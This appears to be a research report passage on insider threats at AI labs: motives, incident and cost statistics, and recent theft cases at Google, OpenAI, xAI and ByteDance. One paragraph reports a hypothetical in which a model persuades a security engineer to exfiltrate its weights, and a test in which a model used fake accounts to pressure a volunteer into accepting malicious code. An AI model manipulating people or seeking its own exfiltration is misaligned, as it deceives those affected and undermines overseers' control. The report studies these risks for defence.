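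Much of the evidence about motive also comes from people with a reason to shade it. Herbig warns that caught spies tend to describe their past intentions generously, and that for some of them no other evidence exists. Prosecutors can prove a bank transfer more easily than resentment. Motives can also change during the crime. NPSA's *If you have people, you have an Insider Risk* examines the case of David Smith, a security guard at the British embassy in Berlin who spied for Russia. It notes that money often becomes important only later, once disgruntlement or ideology has faded. A researcher classifying motives who reads about the payments could easily mistake the reason someone continued for the reason they started.

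Insiders' motives also seem to depend on what their jobs give them access to, such as money at a bank or equipment they can shut off at a power company. In a study reported in CU Times' *Greed Most Common Reason for Insider Crimes in Financial Services* (2004), 81% of insiders at financial firms wanted financial gain. In attacks on critical infrastructure, the most frequently reported motive was revenge, according to Security Magazine's *Refining Insider Threat Profiles*. Security Magazine adds that disgruntlement may be over-reported because it is easy to discover and easy to blame. In CERT's collection, however, only 4.6% of insiders showed signs of disgruntlement, perhaps because court records often leave it out when it isn't relevant to the case.

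### People who steal their own work

CERT's research on intellectual property theft fits AI labs better than the spy studies do. It describes two kinds of thief. The "entitled independent" acts mostly alone and takes something he helped to create, usually to a new job or a business of his own. He feels the work is at least partly his, and he often acts after a disappointment such as a refused promotion. The "ambitious leader" has a larger plan, such as starting a rival company or supplying a foreign organisation. He persuades colleagues to join him, partly because they have access to material he doesn't.

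MICE has no obvious place for either of them. Both expect some benefit, so an analyst could classify the motive as money, but the entitled independent may only want to keep doing the same work somewhere else. Intel's (2015) longer list of motives includes "organizational gain", which better describes an employee who steals to help a new employer. InformationWeek's *The Mind of the Inside Attacker* reports that about 65% of intellectual property thieves had a new job lined up, and that moral or political motives were typically absent. Three-quarters had permission to access what they stole.

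The two profiles call for different defences. A company might stop an entitled independent by checking what he has downloaded when he resigns and talking to him about who owns it. Those steps would often come too late to stop an ambitious leader, whose colleagues may have been collecting files for months. Splitting sensitive work between teams helps more against him, because he has to recruit more people and each of them might report him. *The prince of insiders*, a paper on this kind of theft, criticises researchers for treating malicious insiders as one group, often a group of disgruntled employees. A lab that looks only for disgruntled employees would miss a contented researcher who is about to start her own company.

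Looking for people with a strong sense of entitlement wouldn't work well either. *Assessing the Mind of the Malicious Insider* describes a late-1990s study for the US Defense Department that linked entitlement, weak loyalty and flexible ethics to higher insider risk, but such traits rarely lead to malicious acts. Suppose 200 of a lab's 1,000 researchers feel strongly that their work belongs to them, and two of the 200 will steal. If the lab treated all 200 as suspects, it would be wrong about 198 of them and would give them a new grievance.

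### Which motives fit AI staff?

AI companies have had too few public cases to count motives as Herbig did, so any ranking has to rely on comparison with other fields. Career advancement is probably the most common motive for taking code and algorithmic insights. Researchers move between a small number of competing labs that work on similar problems, and what they learned at one lab is part of their value to the next. A researcher with this motive need not be poor or unhappy. High pay may reduce the temptation to sell secrets, but it does less to reduce the wish to do well in a new job.

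Recognition could also make a researcher talk. James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer who was another of Kuo's sources, ran a consulting business with only one client. Kuo paid him between $800 and $1,500 for each "opinion paper", and prosecutors later described the papers as thinly disguised versions of classified reports. An AI researcher who writes paid briefings for an outside firm could similarly start by sharing general expertise and end up sharing company secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts rated human intelligence threats to algorithmic insights as highly feasible for attackers at every level of RAND's scale, including amateurs.

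People who spend a year developing a training method are likely to feel a strong sense of ownership over it. The line between general skill and a trade secret isn't always obvious to them. Copying the code is a clearer breach than remembering the idea, but both can feel like keeping their own work.

Some insiders act out of loyalty to another country. Of the 23 naturalised citizens in Herbig's latest group, 17 had divided loyalties as a motive, compared with 13 of the 44 people born in the United States. These figures help explain why naturalised citizens who spied did so, but they are almost no guide to how likely a naturalised employee is to spy, because the study covers only people who spied. Many offenders with divided loyalties said that they only wanted to help another country, and played down the harm to their own. A researcher who shares an unpublished method with former colleagues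 abroad might similarly see it as helping science.

Different beliefs about AI can motivate different acts. Someone who believes that powerful technology should be open to everyone might publish a model's weights. Someone who believes that the technology is dangerous might leak documents to expose what the company is doing, or sabotage its work, but would have little reason to spread the weights. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, Edward Snowden, who gave classified US surveillance documents to journalists, said that he had gradually become disillusioned and that his ethical concerns had been ignored. His account suggests that companies could prevent some leaks by giving staff a way to raise objections and get an answer. Strong views are not a warning sign in themselves, because researchers can argue, resign or go to a regulator without stealing anything. The larger studies give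 no reason to rank ideology above money or career as a motive.

Attachment to an AI model is a more speculative motive. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes a hypothetical scenario in which a model persuades a lead security engineer at an AI lab to exfiltrate its weights. An engineer who had grown fond of the model, or who believed it was sentient, might be easier to persuade. Levy and colleagues asked eight experts to rate this and four other scenarios. The median rating was "realistic" or better for four of the five, but the experts disagreed widely about which carried the most risk. In the nearest real incident, in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts during a test to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The attempt failed, and it relied on deception and pressure rather than affection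 for the model.

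## How common and how costly is each type of incident?

Careless employees cause at least twice as many insider incidents as malicious ones, according to both main data sources. The cost of incidents is much less certain. Published averages range from about $740,000 to $4.9 million per incident, and the most detailed study mainly measures the cost of responding. For an AI developer, the biggest loss could come from a rival's use of a stolen model, which these studies don't measure.

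### Verizon's count of breaches

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* is the best-known count, published by Verizon, a US telecoms company that also sells security services. It covers more than 31,000 security incidents, using data from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurance brokers. An incident is any event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information. It counts as a breach only if someone confirms that data reached an unauthorised party, and more than 22,000 of the incidents were breaches. The main dataset covers November 2024 to October 2025.

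Internal actors, such as employees, independent contractors and interns, appeared in 12% of breaches, down from 18% a year earlier. Verizon attributes 1,750 breaches to employees' errors, most often sending data to the wrong recipient. That is more than twice the 766 breaches that involved misuse, where someone deliberately used their access in a way the employer didn't allow.

Misuse is not always malicious. The motive was convenience in 60% of misuse breaches, financial gain in 33%, espionage in 4% and a grudge in 4%. In a typical convenience case, an employee emails company files to a personal account to work from home, which makes her a negligent insider rather than a malicious one. Verizon's percentages leave out cases with an unknown motive, but if the same 60% applied to all 766 misuse breaches, only about 300 would be malicious. Careless breaches would then outnumber malicious ones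 by about seven to one.

Errors and misuse also expose different kinds of data. Errors exposed personal data in 98% of cases, while misuse exposed what Verizon calls "secrets" in 27%. Misuse is therefore a bigger concern for a company worried about its research than it appears from the totals.

The internal share varies a lot by industry:

| Industry | Breaches | Share with internal actors |
|---|---|---|
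| Public administration | 2,410 | 44% |
| Education | 1,252 | 22% |
| Healthcare | 1,438 | 19% |
| Finance and insurance | 1,300 | 12% |
| Information | 1,099 | 11% |
| Manufacturing | 2,713 | 5% |
| Professional services | 2,558 | 3% |
| Retail | 806 | 1% |

An AI lab could fit under "information", which includes software publishers, or "professional services", which includes research companies. Neither category's figure is a good measure of how trustworthy the lab's staff are, because industries differ in the work they do and in their reporting rules. Government offices, for example, send a huge volume of correspondence, and some of it goes to the wrong person. The regional figures are even less reliable as a measure of staff behavior. Internal actors appeared in 20% of breaches in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but only 1% in Asia and the Pacific. Differences in how careful employees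 are seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. Verizon points out that disclosure laws and the location of its contributors affect which breaches it can see.

The fall from 18% to 12% doesn't show that insiders are behaving better, because Verizon collected more bulk data this time on extortion and espionage campaigns, which outsiders mostly run. If 100 of 500 breaches involve insiders, their share is 20%. Adding 500 ransomware cases carried out by outsiders lowers that share to 10%, even if insiders cause as many breaches as before.

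### Ponemon's estimates of cost

*2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), the seventh study in a series by the Ponemon Institute, a US research firm, focuses on what incidents cost. DTEX, which sells software for managing insider risk, sponsored the study. According to DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year*, the researchers interviewed 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations in North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia-Pacific, finishing in September 2025. Every organisation had suffered at least one material insider incident, so the averages apply only to affected organisations.

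| Type in the Ponemon study | Share of incidents | Incidents per organisation a year | Average cost per incident | Average cost per organisation a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent | 53% | 13.8 | $747,107 | $10.3 million |
| Malicious | 27% | 6.3 | $742,125 | $4.7 million |
| Credential theft | 20% | 5.3 | $842,462 | $4.5 million |

The yearly costs add up to $19.5 million. The Ponemon Institute's own summary confuses the last two columns in one place, giving $4.7 million as the cost of a single malicious incident. Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* correctly treats it as a yearly total. The three types also add up to 25.4 incidents per organisation, while the study's total of 7,490 incidents works out at only 21, so the table is best read as approximate.

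Credential theft here means compromised accounts rather than disloyal employees. Without it, the yearly cost falls to about $15 million, and malicious insiders account for roughly a third of the remaining incidents. Verizon's data gives a similar share, with misuse making up 30% of errors and misuse combined. The match is probably partly coincidence, because Ponemon counts ignoring company policy as negligence and so would classify many of Verizon's convenience cases as negligence rather than misuse.

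A careless incident costs almost exactly as much as a malicious one, probably because the study mainly measures the cost of responding: monitoring, investigation, escalation, containment, later analysis and repair. Much of that work is the same whether an employee lost a file or stole it. The study includes lost revenue, but it has no category for what a stolen design is worth to a competitor.

Organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident, down from 81 in the previous edition, and contained only 13% within 30 days. The Ponemon Institute doesn't split these times by type. Where containment took more than 90 days, the average yearly cost was $21.9 million, compared with $14.2 million where it took less than 30. Faster containment probably saves some money, but it doesn't explain the whole difference, because complicated incidents both take longer to contain and cost more.

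### Why the figures disagree

Even studies by the same research firm, the Ponemon Institute, give different average costs. Carrier Management (2026) cites IBM's 2025 report on data breaches, which puts the average malicious insider incident at $4.92 million, more than six times the figure in the DTEX study. Ponemon has gathered the data for IBM's reports for 21 years, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). Another Ponemon study, for the security company OPSWAT, found an average of $2.7 million for breaches of files by negligent or malicious insiders, according to BetaNews' *Insider breaches hit 61 percent of enterprises*.

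Much of this gap probably comes from what each study counts as an incident. IBM's report covers data breaches, while the DTEX study includes anything that results in the "diminishment" of an organisation's core data, networks or systems (Ponemon, 2026, *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks*). A broader definition includes more small incidents, which lower the average.

The threshold for counting an incident affects frequency even more. In addition to breaches, Verizon analysed about 4.3 million alerts from data loss prevention software, which watches for data leaving a company. Employees with no malicious intent triggered all of these alerts by sending data somewhere their company didn't trust. Source code was the most common type of data in the alerts involving generative AI tools. An AI lab that counted every such alert as an incident could record thousands a year,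 while one that counted only confirmed breaches might record none.

Studies also differ in whom they count as an insider. Verizon treats former employees as external, so an engineer who uses his old employer's files at a new job may not be counted as an insider. It also attributes breaches involving stolen credentials to outsiders. Stolen credentials played some part in 39% of breaches, and counting those as insider incidents, as Ponemon does, would raise the insider share from 12% to roughly half. Verizon's separate "human element" measure, which covers unintentional human involvement, is 62%. The same report can therefore be cited for a figure as low as 3%, for misuse, or as high as 62%, depending on what is counted.

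Unwitting and coerced insiders are hard to identify in either source. DTEX puts credential theft under "outsmarted" employees, which mixes people who were tricked with people whose passwords leaked without their involvement. Neither source has a figure for coercion. The closest is one Verizon contributor's finding that about one in 500 employees had opened compromising material, such as extremist content, on a work computer. That suggests how many employees might be vulnerable to blackmail, but not how often blackmail happens.

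The evidence behind the numbers differs too. Verizon works from case records, though it calls its data a sample of convenience and doesn't claim it represents all breaches. Ponemon relies on interviews with staff, who can look up some costs, such as a forensic firm's invoice, but have to estimate others, such as colleagues' lost hours and lost business.

The malicious share in both sources is probably too low, because neither method can count a theft that nobody notices. Accidents often come to light because someone outside the company reports them, such as a person who was sent an email by mistake. But a researcher who copies files she is allowed to read gives others little reason to investigate. Verizon reports that reviewing the recent activity of people who resign has caught numerous breaches, so companies that do these reviews will report more malicious insiders than companies that don't.

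Sponsors also have an interest in high figures, because an insider risk programme looks cheaper when incidents cost more. That doesn't mean anyone invented the data. DTEX advertises Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026) with the claim that companies with such a programme avoid seven incidents and save $8.2 million. But companies that buy these programmes may differ from others, so a simple comparison can't show that the programme produced the saving. The cost of individual incidents has also grown less than the headlines suggest. Ponemon Institute's *Cost of Insider Threats* (2020) reports an average cost of $871,686 per credential theft in 2019, slightly more than in the latest study.

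Academic collections avoid the commercial problem but share the others. Unlike DTEX, CERT has no security product to sell, but its collection covers only court cases, so it can't show how often incidents happen across companies.

### Lawsuits as a measure of theft

Court filings look like a more neutral measure. Plaintiffs filed around 1,500 federal trade secret cases in the United States in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. That was 20% more than in 2024 and the most in at least a decade. The count comes from Lex Machina, which sells legal data rather than security software.

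However, the number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of thefts. A company can sue only after it has noticed a loss and identified a suspect. Even then, it may decide that a lawsuit would cost too much, attract bad publicity or reveal more about the secret. A thief who has gone abroad may be out of reach, and some disputes go to state courts, which the federal count leaves out.

Counting lawsuits can also overstate insider theft. A suit is only an accusation, and a company may bring a weak one to slow a rival that has hired its staff. Some suits are between business partners and involve no disloyal employee. If companies became more willing to sue, filings could rise by 20% without any increase in theft.

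Charges can also come years after a theft. Mint reports that a hardware engineer who left Google in 2023 was indicted only in 2026, on charges of stealing secrets about its Pixel phones. A jump in one year's cases can therefore reflect thefts from several years before.

The 354 organisations in the Ponemon study reported more than 2,000 malicious incidents in a year, which is more than the number of federal trade secret suits in the whole United States. The comparison is rough because malicious incidents also include fraud and sabotage, and many of the organisations are outside the United States. Still, most thefts of secrets probably don't end up in court.

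### How a rare theft changes the ranking

A few cyber incidents cost far more than the rest, so the average loss is a poor guide to what a typical incident costs. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers about 38,000 US cyber insurance claims with recorded losses, from 2019 to 2025. Half of the losses were above $83,000, a tenth were above $920,000, and the top 2.5% were above $5 million. The average was over $1 million, but Verizon withheld the exact figure.

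The claims data has no separate figures for insiders. It also leaves out uninsured losses, damage to reputation and claims too small to exceed the policy's deductible. An invented example shows what the same unevenness could do to a ranking of insider types. Suppose that an AI lab has the following incidents in an average year:

- 50 careless mistakes, each costing $20,000
- 5 cases of stolen credentials, each costing $800,000
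- 2 malicious incidents, of which 199 in every 200 cost $100,000 and the other one is the theft of a major model, costing $100 million

The average cost of a malicious incident is then:

(199 × $100,000 + 1 × $100,000,000) ÷ 200 = $599,500

| Type | Incidents a year | Average cost per incident | Average cost a year | Worst single incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless mistakes | 50 | $20,000 | $1 million | $20,000 |
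| Stolen credentials | 5 | $800,000 | $4 million | $800,000 |
| Malicious insiders | 2 | About $600,000 | $1.2 million | $100 million |

Careless mistakes are the most common type of incident, stolen credentials cost the most on average, and malicious insiders do the most damage in the worst case. A manager could justify ranking any of the three first.

In most years, the lab's own records would make malicious incidents look like a smaller problem than they are. With two such incidents a year, the lab would suffer a major theft only about once a century. In all other years, the recorded cost would be $100,000 per incident.

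A survey could badly misestimate the average cost of a malicious incident. If researchers studied 100 identical labs for a year, they would cover 200 malicious incidents and expect to find one major theft. The chance of finding none is 0.995^200, or about 37%, and they would then report an average cost of $100,000. If they found two, they would report $1.1 million, even though the labs faced the same risk in both cases. The survey would also miss any theft of a lab's best model that the lab didn't notice or didn't admit to an interviewer.

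### What carries over to AI labs

The ranking by frequency probably applies to AI labs. Their employees mistype addresses and misconfigure storage as employees elsewhere do, so carelessness probably causes most of their insider incidents. The published figures are a reasonable starting point for estimating the cost of routine responses, because a lab needs the same investigators, lawyers and staff time as another technology company. In the Ponemon Institute's study, technology and software organisations spent an average of $24.2 million a year. Organisations with fewer than 500 staff spent $8.9 million, and those with more than 75,000 spent $28.4 million.

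The value of a lab's secrets doesn't fall with its headcount, though, and a company of a few hundred people can hold a model that many governments would like to have. The usual measures of recovery also work poorly for secrets. If a lab closes an employee's account and recovers her laptop within 67 days, a survey would count the incident as contained, but a competitor who learned a training method from her would still know it.

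Breach counts are also a poor measure of research theft. Breach notification laws mainly protect personal data, so a company may have to tell a regulator if it emails customer records to a stranger, but will often have no such duty if an employee takes an unpublished training method to a rival. The incidents that matter most to an AI lab are therefore less likely to appear in public datasets.

Strategic loss is the largest gap in the cost data. A lab still has its weights after someone copies them, so there may be no repair bill to measure. The cost of training the model measures the thief's savings rather than the lab's loss, which depends on whether the thief competes for the same customers and how soon a better model makes the stolen one obsolete. If a foreign state uses the model in secret, the lab might lose no revenue. If a criminal group uses it for cyberattacks, much of the cost will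 fall on other people and won't appear in the lab's accounts.

This uncertainty is large enough to change how the types rank by cost. In the invented example, malicious insiders cost less per year than stolen credentials if a major theft costs less than about $380 million. If a major theft costs $1 billion, malicious insiders cost about $10 million a year, more than the other two types combined. A lab can estimate the cost of careless mistakes from a few years of its own records. For the theft of a major model, testing a wide range of losses and probabilities would be better than using an average from a survey of other companies.

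## What have malicious insiders at AI companies done so far?

The surveys don't count AI developers separately, so the best evidence about their malicious insiders comes from individual cases. Of the six recent cases below, only one has ended in a conviction, that of Linwei Ding for stealing trade secrets from Google. The other five rest on criminal charges, lawsuits or a company's own account, and some of the accusations may be wrong. Most of the cases involve documents or know-how, and none involves a confirmed theft of model weights.

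### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding, also known as Leon Ding, as a software engineer in 2019. His job gave him access to confidential information about the data centres where Google trains large AI models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he took material on Google's Tensor Processing Units (chips the company designs for AI), its systems built on graphics chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer, and a custom networking component called SmartNIC. This is engineering know-how, similar to algorithmic insights but about the machines that train models rather than the training methods.

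Ding uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. By about June 2022 he was in talks to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, he visited Rongshu in late 2022 and joined its investor meetings from around December. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. In a document he circulated that November, he claimed experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

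He did not tell Google about either company. Prosecutors also alleged that, while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, he had an intern use his Google badge several times to make it look as if he was at the office.

Google became suspicious in December 2023, seven months after the last upload. That month, Ding downloaded the stolen material to his own computer. Google took his work laptop on 4 January 2024, the day before he planned to resign, according to Tweak.dk's *Tidligere Google-ingeniør tiltalt for tyveri af AI-hemmeligheder*. The company then investigated and reported him, and federal agents arrested him that March.

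The copying may have gone unnoticed for so long partly because documents are small. At 3 kilobytes a page, 2,000 pages of plain text come to 6 megabytes, or three millionths of a two-terabyte weight file. Even if diagrams made Ding's files a thousand times bigger, they would be only 0.3% of the size of the weight file.

News reports differ on how much Ding took, but their figures are compatible. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* gives the three common ones. Prosecutors first accused Ding of uploading more than 500 confidential files. In a replacement indictment in 2025, they raised the number to more than 1,000 unique files. At the trial, they presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages. An average of two pages per file would be low for engineering documents, so the page count probably covers only the material prosecutors relied on in court.

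### Why the espionage convictions fell

The original indictment charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft. The later one had seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires the defendant to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agent. On 29 January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts (Steptoe, *Weekly Sanctions Update*, 2026).

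Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions on 20 August and left the theft convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that no rational jury could have been sure that Ding, between May 2022 and April 2023, knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

The dates in that ruling matter because Ding's clearest approach to the Chinese state came later. At the end of 2023, he applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai city government and said he planned to help China build internationally competitive computing power. The application is good evidence of what he wanted by then, but much weaker evidence of what he wanted when he started copying files a year and a half earlier. He may also have simply told officials what they wanted to hear.

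Articles from before 20 August that describe Ding as convicted of espionage are therefore out of date. Some later articles, including China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), still mention the espionage conviction without adding that the judge had overturned it.

In August, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Less than two weeks later, at the sentencing hearing, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". These descriptions are hard to reconcile, though he may have meant that Ding was persistent but unskilled.

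On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*), while the defence wanted three months of home confinement. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what Ding had done. American sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on the victim's financial loss, which is hard to prove when the victim still has everything the thief copied.

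### Sanctions and an appeal

On 19 October, the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese entities: MiraclePlus, which invests in start-ups and runs programmes for founders, and three related investment partnerships. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which it had used only once before and never against Chinese entities, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026).

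The sanctions are consistent with the August ruling. The sanctions law covers foreign companies that knowingly took part in or benefited from a significant theft of American trade secrets, whether or not a government gained anything, and the State Department doesn't need to convince a jury. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's government strongly objected. A week later, China's commerce ministry published draft rules that would let it restrict investment and trade by foreign entities it accuses of infringing Chinese trade secrets.

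Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, so the theft verdicts may not be final either.

If they stand, he is clearly a malicious insider, but it is less clear whether he was self-initiated or recruited. The first upload came a few weeks before the earliest reported job talks, which suggests that he started on his own, though Rongshu could have contacted him earlier. He probably wanted both money and career advancement, since he pursued a senior job at one start-up and then founded another. His plans resemble those of CERT's "ambitious leader", who steals to build a rival business. Unlike most people of that type, he isn't known to have persuaded any colleagues to copy files for him.

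### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Prosecutors have not proven any of their allegations about Abdulrahman Alfozan, and he has pleaded not guilty. He is a 35-year-old Saudi national who joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* describes him as a product team engineer.

On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). People used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans, commercial partnerships and dealings with governments. Alfozan, the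 Saudi national arrested over the device, was not authorised to attend those meetings, but security cameras had recorded him near the room on several dates.

If the allegations are true, he used his building access to listen in on conversations his job didn't entitle him to hear. Controls on files and accounts would do little to stop this, since executives discuss many of a company's secrets aloud before anyone writes them down.

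OpenAI said it used its own AI models to identify the person responsible. Prosecutors allege in the complaint that Alfozan asked a workplace software tool about meeting rooms and where the company's leaders sat. They also say that a chatbot account associated with his wife contained questions about building and hiding a recorder (Hindustan Times, *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device*, 2026). The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

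Investigators then found more than 160 hours of audio, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times. The discovered device could have recorded at most 72 hours in two or three days, so much of the audio must have come from somewhere else, such as an earlier installation or another recorder. Investigators also found a similar device in Alfozan's bag. Prosecutors say that he recorded dozens of OpenAI meetings in three weeks in September, including at least one with representatives of a foreign government. If they are right, the recording continued for weeks before anyone noticed.

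Prosecutors also say he used AI to transcribe the recordings, sorted them by date and subject, and uploaded some of them to Dropbox. They found pictures on his phone of a confidential document about a partnership. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) reports these details, citing Bloomberg.

### Did he act for Saudi Arabia?

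Prosecutors say that in 2025 and 2026 Alfozan often exchanged WhatsApp messages with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family. In the reported messages, the royal told him that Saudi Arabia was launching an AI initiative and wanted him to join. Prosecutors didn't say whether the royal had directed him to install a recorder or steal anything, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* (2026), which cites CNBC's reading of the court filing.

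Antena 3 reports that he was also in touch with officials of the Saudi communications ministry, including the minister, in August and September. He allegedly looked for internal information about OpenAI's meetings with that ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. But some contact between him and the minister is unsurprising, because he was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, regularly attended events that brought Silicon Valley and Saudi Arabia together, and had hosted a round table that the minister attended.

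Alfozan had planned to fly one-way to Riyadh with his wife and son on 12 October. They left without him after his arrest. Prosecutors allege that a Saudi military official bought their business-class tickets, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026).

His lawyers deny that he has any covert ties to the Saudi government and portray him as a tinkerer whose curiosity went too far. Another possibility is that he collected the recordings for his own use in a future job in Saudi Arabia. His alleged interest in the ministry's visit fits espionage or career advancement better than curiosity. The most important open question is whether he passed the recordings to anyone. Uploading a file to Dropbox could be a way to share it, but many people use Dropbox to back up their own files.

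OpenAI said shortly after the arrest that it had "no indications" "at this time" that he had inappropriately accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The company has an interest in reassuring customers, but nothing prosecutors have said since contradicts the statement. It doesn't cover what he may have learned from the meetings.

### The dispute over his bail

On 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused to release Alfozan because of a "significant" risk that he would flee, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay his whole bail. Tse compared the offer to a blank cheque, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

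On 27 October a grand jury indicted Alfozan only for intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. That charge doesn't require prosecutors to prove he meant to give the recordings to a foreign state. Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case, also had doubts about holding Alfozan without evidence for a more serious charge, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

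Tse changed his mind on 24 November and granted the engineer bail of $1 million, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. He said that, as things stood, the case was not about spying, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. A week earlier, prosecutors had said they knew of nothing showing that the engineer had spied, taken trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. But at the hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on the engineer's computer. Both statements can be true, because having such material doesn't prove that he stole it, but the prosecution's position is less settled than its first announcement suggested.

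The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, and a federal judge was due to hear the request on 3 December 2026, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). The trial is set for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

### Other cases

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok models. xAI alleged that Li sold about $7 million of company stock, accepted a job at OpenAI and copied confidential files to a personal device shortly before he resigned. xAI said it found the copying in its security logs and that, when it questioned Li, he admitted taking files. A federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

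xAI also sued OpenAI. In February 2026 a judge dismissed that lawsuit, while allowing xAI to amend it, because xAI had described misconduct by its former employees without adequately alleging that OpenAI itself had done anything wrong. Employers often face this difficulty. Logs can show that someone copied a file, but the evidence of what happened to it afterwards is usually at the rival company.

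In February 2026, prosecutors accused Samaneh Ghandali, a hardware engineer who had left Google more than two years earlier, of taking hundreds of files from Google and other technology companies with her husband and sister. The files allegedly included secrets about the security of phone processors. Her sister had also worked at Google, and her husband worked at another chip company. Google's security systems flagged Ghandali's activity in August 2023, and the company cut off her access. Prosecutors allege that the family took some of the material to Iran, but the charges are theft and obstruction, not economic espionage. The case is relevant here mainly because Google develops AI.

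The only alleged saboteur of the six was an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. ByteDance said in October 2024 that it had fired him that August for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. Press reports suggested that he was unhappy with how the company allocated computing resources. Online rumours claimed that he had disrupted more than 8,000 chips and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars, which ByteDance said was exaggerated. The company later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). Data loss alarms would not detect this kind of sabotage, because no data leaves the company.

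The newest accusation dates from November 2026, when OpenAI accused Apple and two former employees of stealing OpenAI's trade secrets. One of the two had left Apple, spent six months at OpenAI and gone back to Apple in June. OpenAI alleges that he sent dozens of documents about prototypes to his personal phone numbers and presented OpenAI's projects to Apple executives in July, according to WAM's *OpenAI accuses Apple of stealing trade secrets, obstructing suppliers* (2026). OpenAI made the claim while defending itself against a lawsuit Apple had filed in July, so it has an obvious reason to present the facts in the worst light.

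### The cases compared

Only Ding's row describes facts that a jury has accepted. In the other rows, "malicious" is conditional on the accusations being true.

| Person | Role | Asset | Type | Motive | How it came to light | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Software engineer | Documents on AI chips and supercomputers | Malicious, probably self-initiated | Probably career and money; no proven intent to help China's government | Google grew suspicious shortly before he planned to resign | Convicted of theft; just under a year in prison; appealing |
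| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Product engineer | Conversations in executive meetings | Malicious; unclear whether anyone recruited him | Disputed | Staff found a recorder | Indicted for interception; pleaded not guilty; bail in dispute |
| Xuechen Li, xAI | Engineer | Confidential files | Malicious, apparently self-initiated | Probably a new job | Security logs | Lawsuit; temporary limits on his work |
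| Samaneh Ghandali, Google | Hardware engineer | Documents on phone processors | Malicious, with two relatives | Unclear | Google's security systems | Indicted |
| Intern, ByteDance | Research intern | None taken; model training disrupted | Malicious, self-initiated | Reportedly a grievance | Internal investigation | Dismissed and sued |
| Returning Apple employee, OpenAI | Not stated | Documents on prototypes | Malicious; unclear whether Apple recruited him | Probably a new job | Not stated | Accusation in a lawsuit |

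### What six cases can show

In five of the six cases, the alleged target was documents or conversations. This is roughly as expected, since they are easier to reach and copy than model weights. But the cases don't show how often each kind of theft happens, because companies choose which thefts to report and might have stronger reasons to keep quiet about the more damaging ones.

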